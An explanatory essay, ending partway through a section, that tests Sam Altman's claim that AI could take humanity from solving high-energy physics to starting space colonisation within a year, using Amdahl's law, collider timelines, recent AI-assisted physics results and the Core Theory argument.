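# From solving high-energy physics to colonising space in a year: how far AI research could compress technological timelines

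## The claim and how to measure it

New science usually takes years or decades to become working technology. Some of the people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to shorten that wait greatly by doing much of the research. In one of the boldest examples, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that humanity might "go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonization the next". High-energy physics studies the smallest parts of matter and the forces between them, and physicists do much of it by colliding particles in accelerators. The "singularity" of the title is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer follow or predict events.

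Altman put a "maybe" in front of the claim and meant it as an illustration of speed. It follows his remark that it is hard to imagine today what people will have discovered by 2035, which gives it a rough date. The same sentence gives a second example, in which a breakthrough in materials science comes a year before brain-computer interfaces that carry large amounts of data.

Elsewhere in the essay Altman describes two ways this could come about. AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. Once people have built the first million humanoid robots the ordinary way, those robots might also run the whole supply chain, from mines to trucks to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He expects intelligence and energy, which he regards as the fundamental limits on progress so far, to become abundant in the 2030s. Still, he thinks the change will feel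 manageable to live through. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summed up the essay as a forecast of gradual transformation in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

Altman had already mentioned physics and space together in "The Intelligence Age", an essay he published in September 2024. The games magazine PC Gamer quotes its list of future achievements: a repaired climate, then a colony in space, then "the discovery of all of physics". These would come "incrementally" and "eventually become commonplace", but the essay gives no date for the colony or the physics. By 2025 Altman was no longer sure of the outcome, but he was willing to name a year. He had also scaled the feats down a little, from all of physics to high-energy physics, and from an established colony to the beginning of colonisation.

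Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) described the earlier essay as enthusiastic but lacking in specifics. The article did pick out one date: Altman expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from September 2024 ends in late 2032. If superintelligence has to come first, that leaves two or three years to solve the physics and start colonisation before the end of 2035.

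### Two readings of the sentence

On the causal reading, the physics makes the colonisation possible. Physicists complete a theory, the theory allows some new engine or source of energy, and a year later engineers are using it to settle space. On the pace reading, AI has sped up everything, so two unrelated achievements that would once have come decades apart happen about a year apart.

Unrelated feats sometimes happen close together even when research moves at an ordinary pace. In July 2012, physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in 1964. A month later, and without any help from that discovery, NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars. So on the pace reading, the one-year gap matters little, and the claim is mainly that both feats will happen by about 2035.

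The wording leans towards the pace reading. Altman introduces the example with a remark about the rate at which new wonders will arrive, and the 2024 list puts space and physics beside the climate as separate items. The obstacles he sees to putting industry in space also support this reading, because they aren't gaps in fundamental physics. TechRadar reported that at a press conference early in 2026 he called data centres in space "ridiculous" for now, citing the cost of launching them compared with the cost of power on Earth, and the lack of a good way to fix a broken chip in orbit.

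The causal reading has some support, though. The phrase "go from" suggests a sequence, and the companion example looks causal, since better materials could plausibly give better electrodes for brain-computer interfaces. In a December 2026 interview, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), Altman also speculated that the laws of physics may permit more than people have assumed, and the causal reading requires a discovery of that kind.

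The causal reading is the stronger claim. It is also easier to test, because it is about the lag between a scientific discovery and its first large-scale engineering use, and there are many historical lags to compare it with.

Both readings leave the endpoints vague. Physicists mean several things by "solving" their field, and colonisation could begin with a small crewed base or with machines that build more machines. Altman gave a hint about the physics endpoint in September 2025, when he asked the physicist David Deutsch about a future model that worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would join gravity to quantum mechanics, and could explain its reasoning. He asked whether it would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Deutsch thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions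 Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Fortune reports that Altman expects young people to find very well-paid work in space within about a decade, which is roughly the date in the essay.

Others have made claims on a similar scale. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 essay that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, has discussed the possibility that advanced AI leads to spacecraft travelling near the speed of light within a year or two.

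Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss how much progress fits into a period. Cotra's example is about how soon a particular machine could follow, so it is closer to the causal reading of Altman's.

### What critics said about the passage

Most criticism of "The Gentle Singularity" addressed its tone, its motives or its view of human beings. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please, came closest to disputing the interval itself, describing the physics and space feats as "compressed into impossibly short timeframes". Its main point was that Altman wrote to persuade, at a time when other AI leaders were warning of mass unemployment. The author had some sympathy for the idea of a gentle transition, because important technologies take a while to get from the laboratory to the market. That delay is also a good reason to doubt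 a one-year gap between solving high-energy physics and colonising space, although the newsletter does not develop this argument.

The hedges also drew criticism. *Sam Altman’s wild essay on ‘Singularity’ sums up AI hype* (2025), a Mashable column reposted by Creative Collaboration, quoted the passage and observed that "likely", "may" and "maybe" were "doing a lot of lifting". This is fair, because a forecast that begins with "maybe" is compatible with almost any outcome.

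But the column also claimed that AI models had made no advances in reasoning, which now looks wrong. Altman's essay predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and it did. 凤凰网 and Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that by December 2026 unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. However, one correct prediction about mathematics is weak evidence for predictions about spacecraft.

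The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through Altman's essay almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, but he quoted only the opening of the sentence about 2035 and left out the physics and the space colonies. He could not see how anyone could expect capable robots by about 2028 and superintelligence by 2035 and still expect people to go on doing roughly what they do now, though he did not object to the speed. TechRadar took the passage as a consolation, offering new opportunities to weigh against lost jobs. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said that Altman's pronouncements often read like "a teenager's first sci-fi novel", a comparison that gives no reason to think that a year is too short.

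Neither Faster, Please nor the Mashable column tried to say how long the step from physics to colony ought to take.

### Breaking a lag into stages

Suppose a discovery takes 20 years to reach its first large-scale engineering use. Those years go into different kinds of work. Researchers develop the discovery into a theory that engineers can calculate with. Engineers design a device, test it, and usually revise the design. Builders construct the first full-size version. Finally, industry scales up by adding factories, suppliers and trained people or machines.

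AI may speed up some of these stages far more than others. If $L_i$ is the usual length of a stage and $s_i$ is the number of times faster it becomes, the new total is

$$T_{\text{new}} = \frac{L_{\text{theory}}}{s_{\text{theory}}} + \frac{L_{\text{design}}}{s_{\text{design}}} + \frac{L_{\text{testing}}}{s_{\text{testing}}} + \frac{L_{\text{construction}}}{s_{\text{construction}}} + \frac{L_{\text{scaling}}}{s_{\text{scaling}}}$$

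The compression factor is the old total divided by the new one, so a 20-year lag cut to 2 years has a compression factor of 10. The table works through an example with invented figures.

| Stage | Usual length (years) | Speed-up | New length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Design | 6 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Testing | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Construction | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Scaling up | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
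| Whole lag | 20 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Theory and design run a hundred times faster here, which cuts ten years of thinking to about five weeks, but the total lag shrinks by less than a factor of six. Infinitely fast thinking would save only those five weeks, whereas doubling the speed of scaling up again would save nine months.

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine helps less and less if part of the program has to run in sequence. The general rule is that the part of a process that nobody can speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. If a share $r$ of the original time resists acceleration completely and everything else runs $s$ times faster, the compression factor is

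$$C = \frac{1}{r + \dfrac{1-r}{s}}$$

However large $s$ becomes, $C$ never exceeds $1/r$.

If half of the 20-year lag is thinking and the other half is work that faster thinking can't speed up, infinitely fast thought would cut the lag to 10 years, a compression factor of 2. Cutting it to one year would require the work that can't be sped up to take at most one year of the original 20, or 5%, even if everything else happened instantly. If everything else ran a hundred times faster instead, that share could be at most about 4%.

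Altman's figures of a decade of research in a year and a decade in a month are speed-ups of 10 and 120. If only the thinking half of the lag speeds up this much, the total falls to 11 years in the first case and to 10 years and one month in the second. So the faster research in the essay cannot shorten the interval to one year by itself. To reach one year with thinking 120 times faster, robots would need to do the other ten years of work about 11 times faster than people do.

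The most important number is how much the physical work can speed up, and Altman does not claim to know it. According to 凤凰网, he said in the December 2026 interview that he expected big progress in biology, medicine and other sciences, but had no strong intuition about how much progress slows when a model needs feedback from the physical world. Sanders adds that Altman admitted experts disagree widely on how much AI can speed up biology while experiments are slow and data is limited. Altman also told his interviewers that society would need limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Such limits would lengthen the thinking stages too.

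Amdahl's law can mislead if one treats the resistant share as fixed by nature. Good enough theory lets engineers replace some tests with simulation, which moves work from a slow stage to a fast one. A designer can skip part of the construction by choosing a device that existing factories can already make. Stages can also overlap. If a company is confident enough in its design to start on the factory before testing ends, adding up the lengths of the stages overstates the total time. Some of the 20 years in a historical lag may also have been idle time, when nobody had the money or saw the use of the discovery, and AI might remove much of that idle time.

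That leaves the serial steps, each of which must wait for the one before it, so adding workers does not shorten the total time. A ten-year endurance test takes ten years however many technicians run it, unless somebody finds a way to learn the same thing sooner.

All of this concerns the lag after a discovery, which is separate from the rate of discovery. Forecasts about AI and science often confuse the two. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes physicists ten times as productive, and each discovery still takes 20 years to become a machine in wide use. Physicists make many more discoveries in the 2030s, but the first of them reaches large-scale use in 2050, as it would have without AI. After that, new technologies arrive ten times as often. Around 2055, great feats would come in neighbouring years, as in the pace reading, but each would rest on 20-year-old physics. With the same lag, any technology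 in large-scale use in 2035 would rest on science from 2015 or earlier.

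## What it would take to solve high-energy physics

The Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles since the 1970s, covers the known elementary particles and three of the four fundamental forces: electromagnetism, the strong force that binds atomic nuclei, and the weak force behind some kinds of radioactive decay. Its best predictions match experiment to 14 decimal places, according to *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026). Solving high-energy physics would mean explaining what the model leaves out.

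The most obvious omission is gravity. Physicists describe it with Einstein's general relativity, in which matter bends space and time. When they apply to gravity the quantum methods that work for the other forces, the calculations break down at very high energies, because the theory needs infinitely many new constants that physicists would have to measure. A theory of quantum gravity would have to avoid this problem.

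The Standard Model also doesn't explain dark matter. Galaxies move as though they contain about five times more matter than ordinary atoms can account for, and no particle in the model has the right properties to make up the difference. The original model gives no mass to neutrinos, very light particles that barely interact with anything, but experiments since 1998 have shown that they have some. The model also can't explain why so much matter exists. The early universe should have made matter and antimatter in equal amounts, and the two should then have destroyed each other almost completely. The model treats them slightly differently, but the difference is far too small to explain the amount of matter that survived.

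The hierarchy problem is less clear-cut, because no measurement contradicts the model. Quantum effects should push the mass of the Higgs boson up towards the highest energy at which the theory still applies. If quantum gravity sets that limit, two unrelated quantities have to cancel to about 30 digits to leave the small mass that physicists measured. Some physicists think this cancellation needs an explanation, and others suspect it has none. They could disagree about whether the field was solved even if they had the final equations.

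### Three meanings of "solved"

In the weakest sense, physicists would have solved high-energy physics once they had a theory that fits all existing data. A confirmed theory would also have predicted something new that experimenters then found. A complete theory would describe all four forces at every energy.

A theory can fit the data long before experiments confirm it, as the Higgs boson shows. Physicists predicted it in 1964 as part of an explanation of why some particles have mass. By 1983 experiments at CERN had found two other particles, the W and Z bosons, at about the masses the theory required. The Standard Model with a Higgs boson therefore fitted the data, but so did some versions of a rival theory, technicolor, in which a new strong force gave the W and Z their mass without an elementary Higgs particle. Physicists at CERN discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, nearly half a century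 after the prediction.

Much of that time went into building machines. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 1994, and it produced its first collisions in 2009. Even a perfect theorist in 1964 would have needed a similar collider.

Theorists' taste has been a poor substitute for experimental evidence. Many of them expected the LHC to find the extra particles predicted by supersymmetry, an elegant theory that would ease the hierarchy problem and supply a candidate for dark matter. The LHC has found none so far.

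Nobody has a complete theory, although a paper that appeared on 25 November 2026 claimed a large part of one. Its author, the Stanford physicist Chandrasekaran, credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with helping to produce a quantum version of gravity, and Altman shared the paper online. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim was unpersuaded. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he used a group of Claude agents to list 21 known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against them. By the agents' count, the paper solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven.

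Oppenheim suggests some quick checks for the next such paper. A candidate theory should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting its microscopic states, have the same symmetry as general relativity, and reduce to general relativity at everyday scales. These are good filters, but a theory could pass them all and still not describe our universe. Mathematicians can have a computer check every line of an AI's proof, but Oppenheim points out that physics has no equivalent.

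### Why thought alone may not settle it

The energy at which quantum gravity should become unavoidable follows from three constants: Planck's constant, the speed of light and the strength of gravity.

$$E_{\text{Planck}} = \sqrt{\frac{\hbar c^5}{G}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{16}\ \text{TeV}$$

The LHC's design energy is 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts), and the Planck scale is almost a million billion times higher. With magnets of the same strength, the energy of a proton ring grows in proportion to its circumference. The LHC is 27 kilometres around, so a similar ring would have to be roughly 2,500 light-years around to reach the Planck scale.

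Physicists can sometimes detect particles too heavy to make, because those particles slightly alter what happens at lower energies. The trouble is how slight the effect usually is. For a particle whose mass corresponds to an energy $M$, in collisions at energy $E$, the typical size is

$$\text{relative effect} \sim \left(\frac{E}{M}\right)^2$$

In 14 TeV collisions, a particle with a mass of 140 TeV would change results by about 1%, which a good experiment might detect. A particle with a mass at the Planck scale would change them by about one part in $10^{30}$, so no planned collider could distinguish two theories that differ only at that scale.

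Several theories can also fit the same data at much lower energies. Neutrinos could get their mass in a theory where they have separate antiparticles, as electrons do, or in one where each neutrino is its own antiparticle. Both theories fit every measurement so far. Observing a certain rare type of radioactive decay would show that the second is right, and experimenters have been looking for it for decades. Dark matter is even less constrained, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from its gravity. Candidates range from particles far lighter than neutrinos to small black holes.

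Thought might get much further if it led to a theory that predicts the numbers in the Standard Model that physicists now have to measure. There are at least 19 of these, such as the strengths of the forces and the quantities that set the masses of the electron and the quarks. If a new theory with no adjustable numbers predicted all of them correctly, few physicists would wait for a collider to test it before believing it. AI could search for such a theory without new data, but nobody knows whether one exists. String theory, the best-developed candidate for a complete theory, once looked as if it might determine these numbers, but theorists now estimate that it has something like $10^{500}$ solutions or more, each with its own values for them.

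### When new collider data will arrive

CERN switched the LHC off on 29 June 2026 for a major upgrade, so there will be no new collisions at its energies for about four years. CERN's *Longer term LHC schedule* (2024) puts first beam in the upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, in June 2030, and the plan runs to 2041. The new machine will produce collisions at up to ten times the LHC's original design rate, at about the same energy. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of collisions, so ten times the data makes a measurement about three times as precise.

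CERN's preferred next machine is the Future Circular Collider, which would be built in a new tunnel 91 kilometres around. Its first version, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, at energies well below the LHC's. These collisions are much cleaner than those between protons, which are made of smaller particles, so physicists could measure the Higgs boson very precisely. A proton collider could later reuse the tunnel and reach much higher energies. The CERN Council aims to decide on the project by 2028, according to CERN (2026).

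Another option is to collide muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. A muon is a single elementary particle, so all its energy goes into the collision, and physicists could use a 10 TeV muon collider to look for many of the same things as a proton collider with much higher energy. But a muon at rest decays in about two millionths of a second. Engineers would have to make muons, gather them into a tight beam and accelerate them before they decay, and nobody has yet shown the whole process working.

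| Machine | Collision energy (TeV) | Status in December 2026 | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Luminosity LHC | 14 | Installation under way | June 2030 |
| FCC-ee | 0.09 to 0.37 | Council decision due by 2028 | Late 2040s |
| Proton collider in the FCC tunnel | About 85 to 100 | Possible later stage | 2070s |
| Muon collider | About 10 | Research, no approved project | About 2050 at the earliest |

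The later dates are goals from planning studies, and a lack of funding could delay them. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost of the FCC at about €16 billion and predicts difficult negotiations. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls how sad American physicists were after Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. The collider would have reached 40 TeV, almost three times the LHC's energy.

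The planners also assumed human builders and ordinary public budgets, so cheap robotic labour could bring the dates forward, though it would have to do so by a lot to make Altman's forecast more plausible. On the present schedule, physicists in 2035 will have about five years of data from the High-Luminosity LHC and none from a more powerful collider. They might well have a theory that fits all existing data by then, but they could have confirmed it only if the new physics is within reach of the upgraded LHC or some smaller experiment.

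### What AI has contributed so far

AI has become extremely good at the calculations theorists do. In 2026 the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, each about a day's work for a leading theorist. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models could solve about 60% of them in September. By the time the set was finished, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for less than $3 each. On several problems, the model's answer differed from the official one, and the official one turned out to be wrong.

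In newer results too, AI has been strongest where people had already posed the problem clearly. The best-known example, from February 2026, concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Guevara and colleagues studied scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is. A gluon can spin in two ways, labelled plus and minus. A textbook argument implies that if exactly one gluon in a collision is minus, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation. The team found that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

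The physicists worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand and got very messy formulas. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A second, internal model then spent about 12 hours producing a proof, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). Harvard (2026) reports that the physicists took another week to check the work and write it up. The AI made a real contribution, but no collider can produce these collisions, because the special alignment requires either a space with two dimensions of time or momenta that are complex numbers.

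Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, treated AI more like a research student, steering Claude Opus 4.5 through a long calculation with written instructions alone. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI’s Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics*, the work took two weeks and more than 110 drafts, and would normally have taken a year.

In August 2026, the former physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons challenged AI to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops, a very high level of quantum correction, in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Anthropic staff did it with Claude within weeks. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), 4gravitons put the cost at about $1,000 and explained that the method was already published but hard to carry out. Another group got most of the same result at around the same time with much less help from AI.

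Two results from the autumn addressed more fundamental questions. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed a way to define the whole Standard Model on a grid of points, without treating the forces as small corrections. The weak force makes this hard, because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and a simple grid adds unwanted right-handed partners. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) reports that Craig had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every case. GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof.

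OpenAI's models also proved that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists in the strict mathematical sense. Yang-Mills theories describe all the forces except gravity. A computer had checked the logic of the proof, but a committee of physicists under the Nobel laureate David Gross still had to check whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found the original formal statement slightly too weak. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but found that it did not properly credit earlier work.

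This is impressive mathematics, but it changes little for anyone making predictions. As 4gravitons explained in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), physicists already had well-tested approximations and simulations for using the theory. Most AI results so far likewise improve physicists' understanding of existing theories, and none explains dark matter or the surplus of matter over antimatter. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) found no major physics discovery led by AI. It did find that submissions in high-energy theory rose about 30% in a year, whereas annual growth had not passed 8% in the previous two decades.

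AI has also begun to do the work of experimental physicists. Analysing one set of collisions often takes a student or young researcher years, most of it spent writing code. In a system from late 2025, language models could only write the code for steps people had laid out. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, gave Claude agents a short description of the goal, past papers and archived data from CERN. The agents chose which collisions to use, estimated the background and the errors, did the statistics and drafted the paper, while other agents reviewed each stage. A human stepped in once, to approve looking at the real data in the region of interest.

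One of these analyses used archived data from LEP, a collider that closed in 2000, to produce a new measurement of how a spray of particles branches as it spreads out from a collision. Moreno and colleagues still want experts to check everything, and say that unusual analyses will need a lot of human work. They also cite Collider-Bench, a benchmark on which no agent reliably beat a baseline that involved a physicist.

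Other teams report similar progress on more routine work. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a supervised agent repeated a published study of simulated collisions at a proposed Chinese collider and came within about 2% of the original values. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that a system of agents at BESIII, a working experiment in Beijing, completes analyses from plain-language requests more than 90% of the time.

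### How far AI could get without bigger colliders

An optimist can reply that physicists could still get much more out of the data they already have. Better analysis that halves the random error in a measurement is worth as much as four times the data, and it costs far less than a collider. Agents could also search decades of archived data for patterns nobody thought to look for.

Reanalysing old data could turn up something important, but only if the archives contain the evidence. LEP's highest energy was about 0.209 TeV, and making a Higgs boson there in the usual way, together with a Z boson, takes about 0.216 TeV. Even the best analysis of its main data could not have found the particle. At the LHC, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, but the detectors keep full records of only a few thousand of those crossings, so nobody can reanalyse the rest.

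AI could also help design better experiments. Moreno and colleagues describe GRACE, a system that reads about an experiment, builds a simulation of it and tests changes to the detector. Its suggestions broadly matched upgrades that physicists already considered priorities. This is a good sign that GRACE works, but it also means the system suggested little that physicists had not already thought of.

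Cheaper accelerators would matter more. In a plasma accelerator, a laser pulse or particle beam drives a wave through ionised gas, and electrons riding the wave can gain up to about a thousand times more energy per metre than in an ordinary machine. Engineers have not yet turned this into a collider with intense, well-focused beams, but if they can, it could reach energies like the LHC's on a much smaller site. Even at 100 billion electronvolts per metre, though, an accelerator would have to be about 13 light-years long to reach the Planck scale.

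Physicists can use natural events to study physics at energies that no collider can reach. The most energetic cosmic rays hit the atmosphere with the equivalent of several hundred TeV in a collider, but a square kilometre of ground gets fewer than one a century. Physicists in Japan monitor a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water for a proton decaying, which many theories that unite the three non-gravitational forces predict. They have seen none, which rules out some theories whose new physics appears at around $10^{13}$ TeV, a thousandth of the Planck scale.

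Astronomers have tested one idea at the Planck scale. In some theories of quantum gravity, high-energy light travels very slightly slower than low-energy light, which could add up to a delay of about a second over billions of years. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope recorded a very energetic photon from an exploding star or stellar collision more than 7 billion light-years away, and it arrived less than a second after the burst began. This is strong evidence against theories with the simplest form of this delay. Many other theories of quantum gravity predict no delay, so the photon cannot help physicists choose between them.

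## Whether space colonisation needs new physics

The causal reading of Altman's sentence holds only if a finished theory of high-energy physics would give engineers something they need for settling space and can't get from the physics they already have. The most careful argument that it wouldn't comes from the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already know all the laws that govern matter in everyday conditions. He calls these laws the Core Theory, which means the Standard Model plus general relativity wherever gravity is not extremely strong. The argument runs as follows:

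1. At everyday energies, the laws of nature take the form of an effective field theory, which works below a certain energy whatever happens above it.
2. The Core Theory has this form and agrees with every experiment in everyday conditions.
3. Such a theory could be incomplete in only two ways: the known particles and forces behave differently from its predictions, or there are others it leaves out.
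4. Neither theory nor experiment leaves room for differences in behaviour large enough to matter.
5. Experiments also show that any missing particles are too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter.

If all this is right, we already know all the laws behind everyday matter. Carroll doesn't extend the claim to dark matter or a final theory, and his reasons for it are good but don't prove it.

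Carroll's "everyday conditions" cover a wide range, because he defines them by the energy of each particle. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts (eV). Fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases about 18 million eV. Carroll sets the upper limit at a billion eV, and experiments have tested the Core Theory thoroughly up to about 100 billion eV.

### Why heavy particles hardly matter

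Effective field theory lets physicists calculate what happens at low energies without knowing what happens at high ones. Skiba (2010), in *TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theory and Precision Electroweak Measurements*, points out that physicists can very precisely predict the light that hydrogen emits without knowing that protons contain quarks. In the 1940s, when nobody understood the weak force, Julian Schwinger calculated a small correction to the electron's magnetism without including that force, and his result was still within a few percent of the measured value.

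Heavy particles shift quantities such as the electron's charge, but engineers use the measured charge, which already includes the shift. Any other effect usually shrinks as $(E/M)^2$, which makes it hard both to detect in colliders and to use in technology. A particle with a mass of 10 TeV would typically change a fusion reaction by about one part in $10^{12}$, and a chemical reaction by one part in $10^{24}$. The effects of quantum gravity are even smaller. Burgess (2003), in *Quantum Gravity in Everyday Life*, estimates that it changes the Sun's gravitational pull at the solar surface by about one part in $10^{88}$.

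A tiny effect can still be important if nothing else causes the same process. The W boson's mass is about 80,000 times the energy released in a typical radioactive decay, yet without the W, neutrons could not turn into protons and the Sun could not burn hydrogen. Physicists noticed its effects long before they discovered it. They had known about radioactivity since 1896, and in 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory of the decays that involve the W, which *The Standard Model effective field theory at work* (2023) describes as the first quantum effective field theory in particle physics. Fermi's theory predicts these decays well without including the W, as *Top quark physics in the Large Hadron Collider era* (2017) explains, so CERN's discovery of the particle in 1983 gave nuclear engineers nothing new to work with.

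Light particles need a separate argument, because the formula doesn't imply that their effects are small. Carroll argues that if a new particle can push an electron around, collisions between electrons and positrons should sometimes produce it. Measurements at LEP implied 2.984 types of light neutrino, with an error of 0.008, and physicists already knew of three. This rules out an unknown particle lighter than about 40 billion eV that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that of the roughly $10^{21}$ that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one hits anything. Searches for new forces have also shown that any with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity.

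### What settlers would need

Settling the solar system would take many technologies, but none of those in the table depends on a particle discovered since 1947.

| Need | Known physics behind it | What is still hard |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Newton's laws, the chemistry of burning fuel | Cost, rapid reuse |
| Propulsion in space | Chemical rockets, ion engines, nuclear heat | Combining high thrust with low fuel use |
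| Power | Semiconductors in solar panels, nuclear fission | Low mass, two-week nights on the Moon |
| Life support | Chemistry and biology | Recycling air, water and food for years |
| Radiation protection | Collisions of fast particles with atoms and nuclei | Heavy shielding, uncertain harm to the body |
| Automated mining and manufacture | Mechanics, chemistry, electronics | Machines that run for years without human repair |

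Radiation is the only item beyond Carroll's everyday range. Most of the cosmic rays that endanger astronauts carry between 100 million and 10 billion eV per proton or neutron. These energies are well within the range experiments have tested, so physicists can calculate what a given shield will stop.

Launch is hard because a rocket has to carry its own propellant. If the exhaust leaves at speed $v_e$ and the rocket must gain speed $\Delta v$, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass is

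$$\frac{m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{final}}} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses, and the exhaust of the best chemical rockets leaves at about 4.5, so the rocket must weigh at least eight times as much on the pad as in orbit. Faster exhaust would help a great deal in space, and engineers still have known ways to get it. In the 1960s American engineers ran nuclear rocket engines on the ground with exhaust nearly twice as fast, but no nuclear rocket has flown since.

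Knowing the laws of physics doesn't tell engineers how a complicated system will behave. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex in Arizona, to live on recycled air, water and food. Over 16 months the oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more. Microbes in the rich soil had been using it up, and the concrete hid the cause by absorbing much of the carbon dioxide they produced. The chemistry was familiar, but people had to run the system for more than a year to find the problem.

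In *How Physics Will Change—and Change the World—in 100 Years*, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek similarly distinguishes the laws of physics from their applications. He says that experiments have tested the Core Theory far beyond what engineering requires. He expects machines that build other machines from raw materials and discusses them as an application of known physics. Such machines are also central to Altman's scenario for rapid growth.

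### What engineers have done with particle discoveries

Nuclear power is the best precedent for the causal reading. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million eV, some 50 million times as much as burning a carbon atom. Fission was also easy to exploit for a fundamental discovery, because uranium can be mined and each nucleus that splits frees neutrons that can split others.

Later discoveries have been much less useful. Carroll writes that the last advance in fundamental physics with a technological use was "arguably" the discovery of the pion in 1947.

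| Particle | Discovered | Average lifetime | Use in engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | 1897 | Stable | Electronics |
| Neutron | 1932 | About 15 minutes outside a nucleus | Nuclear reactors |
| Positron | 1932 | Stable until it meets an electron | Medical PET scans |
| Muon | 1936 | 2 millionths of a second | Imaging volcanoes and pyramids |
| Pion | 1947 | 26 billionths of a second (charged) | Trials of cancer treatment, since abandoned |
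| Neutrino | 1956 | Stable, as far as anyone knows | Trials of reactor monitoring |
| W and Z | 1983 | About $3 \times 10^{-25}$ seconds | None known |
| Top quark | 1995 | About $5 \times 10^{-25}$ seconds | None known |
| Higgs boson | 2012 | About $10^{-22}$ seconds | None known |

Counting the neutrino might move Carroll's date to 1956, but reactor operators don't rely on it. Particles discovered after that decay too quickly to be useful. The Higgs boson lasts about $10^{-22}$ seconds, in which time light travels less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. Before the Higgs was discovered, Carroll's *Technological Applications of the Higgs Boson* invited readers to suggest a specific use for it, even assuming they could make it cheaply. Nobody has built a technology that uses the Higgs since then.

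CERN's *How does the Higgs boson impact everyday life?* is more hopeful, but nearly all its examples are spin-offs from the tools of particle physics. They include the World Wide Web, early touchscreens, radiation monitors for spacecraft and accelerators that treat cancer. Fermilab, an American particle-physics laboratory, adds the superconducting wire in MRI scanners. These are large benefits, and a few would be useful to settlers. But they came from building and running the experiments, so they would have been just as useful if the experiments had found nothing. The web was in use two decades before physicists detected the Higgs boson. An AI that solved high-energy physics by reasoning alone would not produce such spin-offs.

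### What a useful discovery would look like

Physicists have a poor record of predicting how their discoveries will be used. CERN notes that J. J. Thomson did not foresee how much the electron would change society. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the first reactor ran nine years later. In *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow questioned an earlier version of Carroll's claim on similar grounds. He wrote that the ancient Greeks probably thought they understood everyday physics, and so did physicists after Newton.

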